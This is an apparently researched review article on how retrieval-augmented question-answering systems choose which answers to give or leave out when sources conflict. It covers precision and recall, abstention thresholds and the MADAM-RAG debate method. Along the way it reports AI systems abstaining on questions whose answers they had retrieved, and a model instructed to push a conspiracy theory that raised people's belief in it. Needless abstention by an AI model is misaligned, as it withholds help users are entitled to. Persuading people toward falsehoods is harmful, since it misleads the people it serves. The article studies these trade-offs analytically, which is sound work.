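# When AI systems should leave out uncertain answers: precision and recall in question answering from conflicting sources

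## Conflicting sources and the choices open to a question-answering system

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, whereas a classic search engine returns a list of pages. The best-known systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can search the web first and write the answer from the results. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), makes answers more current and easier to check. But the results often disagree, because a page is wrong or out of date, or because the question has more than one right answer. The system can then include a doubtful answer and risk repeating something false, or leave it out and risk withholding something true. Two measures from information retrieval describe this trade-off. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that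 it gives.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the technique its name and its basic design, which combines a retriever that finds text with a generator that writes. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of at most 100 words and used a neural network to turn each one into a vector, a list of numbers. Another network turns the question into a vector, and the retriever selects the handful of passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with it. The generator, a language model, receives the question joined to a retrieved passage and produces an answer. In the original design, it processed each passage separately, and the resulting probabilities were then combined, with more weight on passages that matched the question better. The standard approach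 now is simpler and puts all the retrieved passages into the model's input at once.

The inner product measures how well a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true. A page with the wrong birth year for someone matches a question about that person's birth roughly as well as a page with the right one, so the retriever can return both.

A model can also answer from the many facts that training leaves in its weights, which Lewis and colleagues called its parametric memory. They contrasted this with the index of documents, which engineers can replace as the world changes. When no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, their system still gave it 11.8% of the time on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries.

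### Why sources disagree, and what each case calls for

Suppose a system is asked "When was Michael Jordan born?" and its retriever returns three documents. One gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for the professor Michael I. Jordan, and the third gives 1998 for the basketball player, which is false. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate RAMDocs, a test set that mixes ambiguous questions with planted misinformation.

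The three years conflict for two different reasons. 1963 and 1956 are both right because the question fits two people, so a good response gives both. 1998 conflicts with 1963 because it comes from a bad document, so a good response leaves it out.

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, extended this sort of reasoning to search results in general. They sorted disagreements by cause and gave an expected response for each. Ambiguous questions fall under what they call complementary information. For example, "CI" in a police context can mean confidential informant or circle inspector, and the response should give both meanings without treating them as competing answers. When some pages are outdated, the response should give the latest figure, possibly noting that older ones exist. Search results on the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage, for instance,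 contained 35, 37 and 38, depending on the date of the page. When researchers or commentators actually disagree, such as on whether fasting benefits people with diabetes, the response should set out the positions neutrally.

Misinformation is the case where a system is plainly right to leave an answer out. The fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* premiered on April 4, 2017, but one page gave the premiere date as May 30, the day the season ended. Cattan and colleagues counted a response with both dates as a failure, even though it included the correct date and cited a source for each.

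A newer scheme by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, has six types of conflict, which fall into two groups that largely determine what a system should omit. When sources conflict because of misinformation, outdated facts or faulty inferences, the model should find the one correct answer and drop the other candidates. When they conflict because of ambiguity, differing perspectives or differing levels of detail, it should cover all the answers, so dropping one would be a mistake.

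A document can also conflict with the model's parametric memory, and no general instruction seems to resolve this. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) recalls the search engine that in May 2024 displayed advice to add glue to pizza sauce. The advice came from a joke in a forum thread, and the model's own memory was the better source. But memory is reliable mainly for well-known subjects, so a rule of always trusting memory fails too. Pham and Tran argue that any fixed rule does well either where documents are mostly right or where they are mostly wrong, but not both. A system needs an estimate of how often its documents are right, plus separate evidence about how reliable its memory is on the fact in question. Memory is a good reason to reject 1998 as the basketball player's birth year, but it would be a poor reason if the question were about an obscure namesake.

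The user's instructions also matter, since someone who asks what a document contains wants the document's answer, true or not. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a single false sentence in front of factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. So by default, current models mostly answer from the document, at least when there is only one. When the prompt told models to use their own knowledge, the rate of false answers fell to between 6% and 71% across five models.

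Systems could act on all this fairly easily if they could tell which type of conflict they faced, but identifying the type is hard. Cattan and colleagues found that giving models the correct type raised the share of appropriate responses by about 24 percentage points on average. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested eleven fast classifiers and two Gemini models on identifying the type, and the best result, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, was 70.0%. A system that mistakes ambiguity for misinformation will drop the professor's 1956, while one that mistakes misinformation for ambiguity will keep 1998.

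### How often sources disagree

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) found in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* that one in four ordinary factual questions runs into conflicting search results. They measured this with a dataset they built called QACC. Its questions come from AmbigQA, an existing collection labelled for ambiguity, and they kept only the unambiguous ones, so that each should have a single factual answer. They ran each question through Google and kept up to ten results. A paid annotator then looked at the question alongside each result separately and recorded whether more than one answer was possible. Annotators first had to pass an exam, and 12 of 41 did.

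About 25% of the 1,510 questions had conflicting results. The rate was 29% for the 394 questions in one part of the dataset, 19% for the 303 in another and 25% for the 813 in the third. The conflicted questions had an average of 2.47 different answers each. At least half the results supported the same answer for only 29% of these questions, so a system that chose the most common answer would often choose one that most results did not support.

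The 25% figure may overstate how often sources really contradict each other. Liu and colleagues deliberately used a loose definition, which counts two different answers as a conflict even if the texts behind them are compatible. Only one annotator handled each question. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, agreement on whether a conflict existed was decent but imperfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.615 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The annotators also saw Google's short snippets, not whole pages, and Cattan and colleagues found that snippets can make compatible sources appear to conflict. For "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history.

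*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. The team drew 700 facts at random, used an AI system to search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions, and checked the hits by hand. They also estimate that 4.0% of the answers in AmbigQA, the collection QACC draws on, contradict something elsewhere in Wikipedia. Part of the gap between this 4.0% and QACC's 25% must come from the stricter definition of a contradiction, and part from the difference between one edited encyclopedia and the open web. Pham and Tran cite a higher figure from Yuan and colleagues (2026), who found that 57% of web queries retrieve contradicting paragraphs.

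Cattan and colleagues chose 458 queries from datasets prone to conflict, and their annotators found only five cases where misinformation caused the conflict. The researchers suspect that search engines rank pages with false information below the top ten results. The sample does not reflect everyday searching, but it suggests that when an answer on the ordinary web disagrees with the others, it is more often outdated, or about something else, than false.

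### Counting the two kinds of error

In the example of the three birth years, a false positive is a wrong answer that the system gives, such as 1998. A false negative is a correct answer that it leaves out, such as 1956 in a response that mentions only 1963.

Precision and recall turn these counts into scores. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, set out the standard version for questions with several answers, as used in a yearly contest run by the US standards agency NIST. Let *S* be the number of known correct answers, *N* the number of answers in the response, and *D* the number of distinct correct answers in the response. Then

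precision = *D*/*N*, recall = *D*/*S*, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is a kind of average of the other two that stays low if either of them is low. In the example *S* is 2, because the documents support two correct years. (There are other people called Michael Jordan, but Voorhees counts only answers that the document collection contains.)

| Response | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
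|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963, 1956 and 1998 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1963 only | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1963 and 1956 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No answer | 0 | 2 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the top two rows, the response with all three years has perfect recall but contains a falsehood, and the response with only 1963 has perfect precision but is incomplete. The first has the higher F1, 0.80 to 0.67. F1 also equals 2*D* / (2*D* + false positives + false negatives), so a false positive and a false negative each add the same amount to the denominator. Each response makes one error, but the longer one scores higher because it has two correct answers instead of one. Whether a false year is as bad as a missing year depends on how much each harms the person asking, which F1 doesn't measure.

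### Omitting an item and abstaining on a question

Leaving 1956 out of a response that still gives 1963 is an omission, whereas declining to answer the question at all is abstention. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues define it as refusing to answer a query, but they allow for degrees, so "I can't answer the question, but I suppose..." counts as partial abstention. This still differs from omission, because readers can see that a hedged answer is uncertain but can't see that an answer has been left out.

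This makes it easy to underestimate the harm an omission can do. Someone who wants the professor's birth year can look elsewhere if the system answers "I don't know", but will probably believe a bare "1963", which is the basketball player's birth year. That response misleads them despite having a precision of 1. Adding "the basketball player" to the answer mostly fixes this and takes only a few words.

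A system may also abstain for more than one reason. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) distinguishes between questions that nobody could answer from the given text and questions that a particular model would get wrong. For example, nobody could find Jordan's birth year in pages that discuss only his shoe contracts. If the pages do contain the year but the model is likely to pick the wrong one, that model has reason to abstain, but a better model should answer.

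Abstention applies to whole questions, so it is measured separately, by coverage and selective accuracy. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, which is precision counted over questions instead of items. Systems usually trade one for the other by giving each answer a confidence score and abstaining when the score is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually lowers selective accuracy.

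The results of Kamath and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between precision and recall. Their system, a small model by today's standards, could answer 56.1% of test questions while keeping 80% accuracy on those it answered. Out of 1,000 questions, that means 561 answers, of which about 449 are right and 112 wrong. They also report that a perfect abstention rule would have let the system answer 74.9% of questions at the same accuracy, which implies that answering all 1,000 would have produced about 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. Abstaining therefore removed roughly 290 wrong answers and about 150 right ones.

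## When a wrong answer costs more than a missing one

Abstaining in the last example was worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, but not otherwise. The same comparison can be used to work out how likely a single answer must be to be correct before the system should give it.

### Chow's rule for answering or abstaining

Engineers studied this problem decades ago in machines that read printed characters. The machine could guess at a worn or smudged character or reject it. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) assigned a loss to the consequences of each decision and looked for the design with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave the optimal rule for rejecting. In the general form used in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*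 (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), the system should abstain whenever the expected loss from its best answer is greater than the loss from abstaining.

To apply this to question answering, let a correct answer earn 1 point, abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, where *L* is the error penalty. If the best available answer has probability *p* of being correct, giving it earns on average

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*.

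Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, which means

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, *t*. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (*L* = 1), the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 for *L* = 3 and 0.9 for *L* = 9. With no penalty (*L* = 0), the threshold is 0, so any guess is worth making.

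Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe an equivalent scoring rule in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns *t*. When *t* is 0.75, a test-taker should answer only if they are more than 75% sure.

The rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold the probability falls on. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96. But an error matters if it moves the estimate across the threshold, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are estimated with error. Suppose a system puts its answers at 0.8 when only 60% of them are right. With *L* = 3, it expects to gain 0.2 points per answer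 but loses 0.6. Losses like this occur in practice. Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below zero on factual questions at both *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, even when the prompt stated the scoring, so they would have done better by never answering.

### The same rule for one item in a list

When a question has several answers, the system has to decide about each candidate separately, and leaving out a valid one may do harm of its own. Let a correct inclusion earn *g*, a wrong inclusion cost *L*, and the omission of a valid item cost *m*. Including a candidate is then worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Omitting it costs *m* if it was valid, so omission is worth −*pm*. Inclusion is better when

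*pg* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*pm*, which rearranges to *p* > *L*/(*g* + *m* + *L*).

With *g* = 1 and *m* = 0, this reduces to Chow's rule. The table gives worked examples for three candidates, with *g* = 1 and *L* = 3 held fixed so that only the penalty for an omission changes.

| Candidate | *p* | Value if included | Value if omitted, *m* = 0 | Value if omitted, *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | −4.5 |
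| B | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | −3.0 |
| C | 0.2 | −2.2 | 0 | −1.0 |

If omissions carry no penalty, the threshold is 3/4 = 0.75 and only A belongs in the response. If omitting a valid item loses 5 points, the threshold drops to 3/9, or about 0.33, and B belongs there too. The evidence for B is the same, and including it still loses 0.6 points on average, but leaving it out now loses 3. B should be included whenever the omission penalty *m* exceeds 1, so even a modest penalty can reverse the decision on a middling candidate. A is included and C is left out in both cases.

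The formula assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each wrong or missing item, which isn't always true. Two birth years for the same basketball player can't both be right, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. They can't both pass a threshold of 0.5 or more, but they can both pass a threshold of 0.33, and the response would then contradict itself unless it tells the reader that the sources disagree.

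The case for caution therefore depends on how *L* compares with *m*. Wang and colleagues in effect put *L* above *m* when they suggest that repeating misinformation could do more harm than missing a correct answer. *L* is large if the reader can't easily check the answer, and larger still if the error spreads or is hard to undo. *m* is small if the reader has a better source to turn to when the system gives no answer. The evidence on these three conditions is too mixed to firmly support the case for caution.

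### Whether readers check

A reader who looks up a wrong answer and rejects it loses a few minutes. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people look things up when they are free to. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which was correct for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

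Many participants still relied on the wrong answers. Some checked everything and others checked nothing, depending mostly on how much they already trusted chatbots rather than on the answer itself. So checking protects some readers from nearly all errors and others from almost none, instead of catching the doubtful answers in particular. Participants were also more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong if its tone was friendlier.

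The stakes were low, at £0.10 per question, and people may well check more carefully before taking a medicine or signing a contract. But real consequences at work don't guarantee careful checking. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a study of service workers in which the main reason for not checking AI output was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

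A reader can catch a wrong shop opening time with a phone call, but catching a wrong date for an obscure treaty might take an afternoon in a library. The first condition, that the answer is hard to check, holds only for the treaty date, even if the system is equally unsure about both.

### Whether the error can be undone

False information can still affect people's memory, reasoning and decisions after they have read it as true and then learned explicitly that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued-influence effect (*Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*).

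*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the influence of a false claim. The remaining effect was small on average (r = −0.05) and barely statistically significant. Corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when the correction arrived late. They worked better when the source of the error issued them.

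Researchers still disagree about how to measure how well corrections work. An earlier analysis by Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful, with an effect of 0.11 standard deviations that was not distinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, object that this figure averages two different measures. The first is how far a correction lowers belief once people have read the false claim. The second, which the analysis counted as negative, is the difference between belief after the correction and belief before people read the claim.

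Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend the pooling, partly because only 28% of the experiments measured both effects. But they agree that corrections work to some extent, and estimate the first effect alone at 0.39 standard deviations. They also see signs that studies of ineffective corrections go unpublished, which would make 0.39 too high, and that studies finding little lasting influence do too. The disputed average is informative for setting *L* because, on their definition, a value of zero means that as much of the false claim's influence remained as the correction had removed.

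The best evidence against a lasting effect comes from a study of chatbots. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for it. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the model had misled them, and each false claim was rebutted in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

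That is close to a perfect correction, since it came immediately, addressed every claim and came from the same kind of system that had made the error. Someone who gets a wrong date from a search assistant normally gets no correction. Even when one arrives, its effect may not last. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that reminders significantly extended the effects of corrections, which implies that those effects fade without reminders. A correction may also go unnoticed. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models' responses to information-seeking questions averaged 47 lines, only two or three of which disputed a false statement. After reading an explicit refutation, English-speaking participants rated the false statement as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. When the model disputed the statement only indirectly, both figures were below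 29%.

An AI system's errors are hard to undo even when readers are willing to change their minds. Most people update when someone clearly shows them that a claim was false, but this rarely happens after a wrong answer from an AI system, because the system doesn't detect the error and the reader doesn't notice it.

### Whether the error spreads

An error does more harm if it reaches people who never asked the question. Axios describes two recent cases. The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, and a reporter who covers AI lost a job after publishing quotations that an AI system had made up. In both cases, people who knew AI well passed errors on to readers who had no reason to suspect them.

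People tend to rate a claim as truer when they meet it again, which is called the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) reviews this effect across 182 studies and 31,184 participants. Walter and Tukachinsky also found corrections less effective when the claim had been repeated.

Copies on the web can also mislead other AI systems. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulated this with a network of language-model agents that shared a small artificial web. One agent published articles about something that didn't exist. After five rounds, the researchers removed that agent but left its articles in place, and the other agents went on believing the claim at almost the same rate. In one setting with the model Qwen3-8B, 95.5% accepted it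 both before and after the removal. These were small models in a closed world, so the percentages are weak evidence about the real web. But the mechanism carries over, because a retriever can return a false page long after its author has lost interest in it.

Most wrong answers don't spread this far. If someone gets the wrong release date for a film, forgets it and tells nobody, *L* is very small. The spreading condition applies mainly to answers that people will publish, teach or use in other documents.

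### Whether a better source exists

Classic work on abstention usually assumes that someone competent handles the rejected cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that makes the easy predictions in a field such as medical diagnostics and passes the hard ones to a human expert. Abstaining then does little harm, because the patient still gets a diagnosis.

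If a chatbot gives no answer, a person at home may have no expert to call and will probably search the web or guess. Whether that is better than getting an uncertain answer depends on the question. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people answered medical questions, some with a chatbot's help. Chatbot users who also searched the web were less likely to agree blindly with the chatbot and became more accurate. But people with the chatbot still did worse overall than people without it, so for those questions it would have been better if that chatbot had not answered.

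Other results suggest the opposite. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which searching online to evaluate false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true. In Yazan and colleagues' own study, consulting a second AI system predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search did not. If the alternative is a page of unreliable search results, withholding an answer with a 70% chance of being right may leave the user worse off.

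This condition is also the most likely to change as AI improves. As the system improves relative to its users' alternatives, they lose more when it abstains, so its threshold for answering should be lower.

### Where caution is the wrong policy

Suppose a patient asks which of their medicines interact with a new prescription, and the sources disagree about one of them. A false warning might lead to an unnecessary call to a pharmacist, while a missed interaction might put the patient in hospital. With *g* = 1, *L* = 1 and *m* = 18, the threshold is 1/20, so the system should mention any interaction that has more than a 5% chance of being real.

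Wrongly saying that two drugs don't interact does the same damage as omitting the warning that they do. A careful system would demand strong evidence before saying that a combination is safe and accept weak evidence for saying that it may be dangerous. Precision matters most for reassuring claims and recall for warnings, so a single threshold for every statement about medicines would be wrong for one kind or the other.

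The threshold for warnings can be too low. A warning with a 5% chance of being real is false 19 times out of 20, and patients who see many such warnings may stop reading them, including the true ones. False warnings can also do lasting damage. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* found that negative misinformation kept some influence after a correction, while positive misinformation did not. The corrections reduced the influence of both by about the same amount, but the negative claims had initially moved people's attitudes further.

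A cautious system can also leave out a correct answer because few documents support it. Wang and colleagues tested this on 200 questions that each had two correct answers and no misinformation. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the number supporting the other rose from one to three. When Llama 3.3 70B received all the documents in one prompt, its score for giving both answers fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, because it more often gave only the better-supported answer.

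Here the mistake is in *p*, not in the costs. A system might estimate an answer's probability from the share of documents supporting it. With one document for the professor's 1956 and three for the basketball player's answer, 1956 would get 0.25, even though it is certainly right for the professor. It would fail both the 0.75 and 0.33 thresholds. A threshold low enough to include it would also admit plenty of actual misinformation. The system needs a better basis for its probability than a document count, such as evidence that the four documents describe two different people.

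### Who should set the penalty

OpenAI's published guidance for its models, as Kalai and colleagues describe it, ranks a correct answer first, no answer second, and a wrong answer last. In the scoring used here, that ranking implies only that *L* is greater than zero, so the threshold could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone still has to choose a number, and the right one depends on the use. For example, Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up weight limit for an elevator, which could do more harm.

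The same answer can suit one user and not another. An answer with an 80% chance of being correct is worth 0.6 points on average to someone settling a bet (*L* = 1), 0.2 to a student writing an essay (*L* = 3), and −1 to an editor about to print it (*L* = 9). These values add up to −0.2, so a developer who must use one setting for all three does slightly better by withholding the answer, even though two of them would want it.

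Users can state the penalty in the prompt, but as Kalai and colleagues note, they rarely do. They also have little reason to count harm to others. A blogger who publishes a wrong quotation may suffer almost none of the harm it causes, so the blogger's own *L* will be too low for the post's readers. The developer therefore has reason to set a default for each kind of question, and to let users lower it mainly where the consequences are their own.

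Organisations that deploy these systems often find it hard to say how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one, since that means comparing, say, an injured patient with a minute of a nurse's time. Franc and colleagues show that they can instead fix a maximum error rate and answer as many questions as possible, or fix a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. Both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a threshold on the expected loss. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) similarly limits how often a classifier may abstain. Such targets are easier to agree on, but setting one still means weighing wrong answers against missing ones. They also apply to averages, so a system can meet a 2% error limit while making most of its errors on the few questions that matter most.

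Whoever sets *L* will probably hear far more about wrong answers than about missing ones, because users can't complain about a correct answer they never knew the system had. A developer who goes by complaints will tend to set the threshold too high. To avoid this, the developer can check what the system withheld. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) did this for a retrieval product sold by their own company, CustomGPT.ai, by comparing each failure with the text the product had retrieved. In pilot runs, a third of the failures were abstentions on questions whose answer was in that text.

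## Leaving doubtful items out of a list of answers

Wang and colleagues suggest that a false positive could do more harm than a false negative when discussing an experiment in which their method, MADAM-RAG, became slightly more precise and slightly less complete as it ran. Whether the experiment supports this suggestion depends on what the method left out and why.

### How RAMDocs is built

RAMDocs, the test set that the Michael Jordan example illustrates, has 500 questions. They come from AmbigDocs, an earlier dataset of questions about names that several people or things share. For each question, Wang and colleagues picked one to three of the valid answers at random and searched the web for pages that support them. They cut the pages into chunks of up to 100 words and kept one to three chunks per answer. They deliberately varied the number because on the real web one correct answer may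 have many supporting pages and another only one.

Each question has up to two documents containing misinformation. These are additional retrieved documents in which a plausible wrong answer that fits the text replaces the correct one. Each question also has up to two documents that are irrelevant or of poor quality.

On average, a question has 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents. Of those documents, 3.84 support a valid answer, 0.61 support a wrong one and 1.08 are noise. About six times as many documents therefore support a valid answer as a wrong one, and a method that dropped answers at random would mostly drop valid ones.

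### How MADAM-RAG decides what to drop

MADAM-RAG stands for "Multi-agent Debate for Ambiguity and Misinformation in RAG". It works as follows:

1. The system gives each document to its own agent, which is a copy of the same language model. The agent sees only the question and that document, and writes an answer with an explanation.
2. An aggregator, which is a further model call, reads all the agents' responses and writes a single list of answers with its own explanation.
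3. Each agent receives this list and explanation alongside its document, and either keeps its answer or changes it. The aggregator then writes a new list.
4. The process stops when no agent has changed its answer since the previous round, or after three rounds. The aggregator's last list is the response.

Separate reading protects answers with little support, because an agent that has only the professor's document will report 1956 no matter how many other documents describe the basketball player. It also takes more computation. With an average of 5.53 documents, a round takes about 6.5 model calls, so three rounds take about 20, compared with one for an ordinary prompt.

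The aggregator still has to determine whether 1963 or 1998 is wrong for the basketball player. Its prompt includes this question as a worked example and simply labels 1998 an error. Because the player is so famous, the model can probably identify the wrong year from parametric memory.

Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about RAMDocs and similar datasets in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They wrote questions about invented company facts, such as how much food waste a fictional market had cut, and no model they tested could answer any of them without documents. Each question came with one document that gave the current answer and others that were false, outdated or irrelevant. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, answered 17.78% of the questions correctly with five documents and 10.56% with ten. They didn't test MADAM-RAG, and each question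 had a single right answer, but rejecting a false document is much harder when a model can't answer from memory.

MADAM-RAG also doesn't estimate how likely an answer is to be right. The aggregator's instructions are to give "all possible correct answers", with no mention of leaving out doubtful ones. A developer who considers false positives especially harmful therefore has no threshold to raise, as they would with methods that score each claim and remove those with low scores. Some of those methods also offer a statistical guarantee.

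### Scores on RAMDocs and two other test sets

Wang and colleagues score responses by exact match. A response is correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the wrong answers that only misinformation documents support.

The MADAM-RAG paper compares its method with three alternatives. One answers using only what the model learned in training, and another puts all the documents into a single prompt. The third, Astute RAG, writes out relevant knowledge from the model's training, groups it with the documents that agree, and answers from the most reliable group. Besides RAMDocs, the paper uses 1,000 questions from AmbigDocs, which has ambiguity but no misinformation, and 1,000 from FaithEval, where the documents conflict and only one answer is correct.

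| Test set | Model | Memory only | Single prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMDocs | Llama 3.3 70B | 5.80 | 32.60 | 31.80 | 34.40 |
| RAMDocs | Qwen2.5 72B | 4.20 | 20.60 | 20.80 | 26.40 |
| RAMDocs | GPT-4o-mini | 2.50 | 25.00 | 13.00 | 28.00 |
| AmbigDocs | Llama 3.3 70B | 4.30 | 54.20 | 46.80 | 58.20 |
| AmbigDocs | Qwen2.5 72B | 1.80 | 41.20 | 39.80 | 52.70 |
| AmbigDocs | GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 51.50 | 15.00 | 63.00 |
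| FaithEval | Llama 3.3 70B | 26.70 | 27.30 | 37.10 | 43.10 |
| FaithEval | Qwen2.5 72B | 26.40 | 38.50 | 44.60 | 57.70 |
| FaithEval | GPT-4o-mini | 31.00 | 21.00 | 34.00 | 38.50 |

MADAM-RAG has the highest score in every row, but its lead over a single prompt on RAMDocs is small. With Llama 3.3 70B, the lead is 1.8 points, or nine questions out of 500, and could easily disappear with a different sample of questions. On FaithEval, the lead with the same model is 15.8 points. All three models date from 2024, so current ones may do considerably better.

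The best RAMDocs score, MADAM-RAG's 34.40%, is lower than a system could get without rejecting any answers. RAMDocs has an average of 0.61 false documents per question, so at least 39% of its questions have none. A system that read every document perfectly and repeated every answer it found would be fully correct on all of those questions. MADAM-RAG must therefore have failed on some of them. On those questions, it most likely left out valid answers, and more caution would make such omissions more common.

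### What the extra rounds change

To find out which parts of the method matter, Wang and colleagues ran it with Llama 3.3 70B on RAMDocs and FaithEval, allowing one, two or three rounds. They also tried removing the aggregator and joining the agents' answers instead.

The precision argument is based on results from RAMDocs with the aggregator in place. Precision rose from 67.41% with one round to 68.52% with two and 68.57% with three, while recall fell slightly. Nearly all the gain in precision came in the second round.

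Whether this was worthwhile depends on how far recall fell. F1 after one round was 68.63, which together with the precision figure puts recall near 70%. So for every 100 valid answers, the system gave roughly 70 of them, plus 34 wrong answers. If recall later fell by one point, precision of 68.57% would mean 69 right answers and 32 wrong ones, so the extra rounds removed about two errors for each right answer lost. If recall fell by three points, they removed only about one error for each right answer lost. Under the item-inclusion rule, the extra rounds are worthwhile in the first case if *L* is more than about half of *g* + *m*, and in the second only if *L* is at least about equal to *g* + *m*.

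Wang and colleagues write that adding the aggregator in round one raised accuracy from 30.00 to 37.80 on RAMDocs, but the 37.80 probably belongs to FaithEval. The full three-round system scores only 34.40 on RAMDocs. On FaithEval it scores 43.10, and they credit 5.30 points of that to the extra rounds, which leaves exactly 37.80. The 30.00 may be a misprint for 3.00. On FaithEval, the version without an aggregator gained 21.10 points over three rounds, and the aggregator added 19 points, which would put that version's first-round score at about 3.

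If 37.80 is the first-round score on FaithEval, about two-thirds of MADAM-RAG's lead over a single prompt existed before any debate. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *To Isolate or to Score?*, found a similar pattern in smaller models, though they didn't test MADAM-RAG. On a set of contradictory documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered 13.9% of questions correctly when it read everything together. It reached 50.6% when it read randomly chosen documents one at a time and the most common answer was used. Adding three agents to score the documents didn't improve on this (50.2%).

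The result didn't hold for every model. Mistral 7B gained 19 points from the scoring. Qwen3 8B already reached 60.8% with all the documents together and gained nothing from reading them separately, so strong models may benefit less from MADAM-RAG's basic design than the 2024 models did. Voting for the most common answer would be a poor way to build a list because it would drop 1956, the answer for the professor.

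### Uneven support and added misinformation

When one answer had fewer supporting documents than another, a single prompt was more likely to drop it. This imbalance lowered MADAM-RAG's score less. The design should have this effect, because an answer found in only one document always has an agent reporting it.

Another test used 200 RAMDocs questions with two correct answers, each backed by one document. Wang and colleagues added one to three documents supporting a false alternative. The scores of the single prompt and Astute RAG both fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell, but it stayed higher than theirs however many documents were added.

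Counting documents also fails here, because three false documents give the false answer more support than either correct answer has. The falling scores suggest that the agents' explanations are often no better than a count for deciding which documents to believe.

### Whether the results justify preferring precision

Wang and colleagues interpret the higher precision and lower recall as a sign of caution. They argue that where sources conflict heavily, "it may be preferable for a model to be cautious and omit uncertain answers". This is a reasonable judgement about which errors are worse, but the experiment doesn't test it. No reader used the responses, nobody measured harm, and every wrong answer counts the same, whatever it is about.

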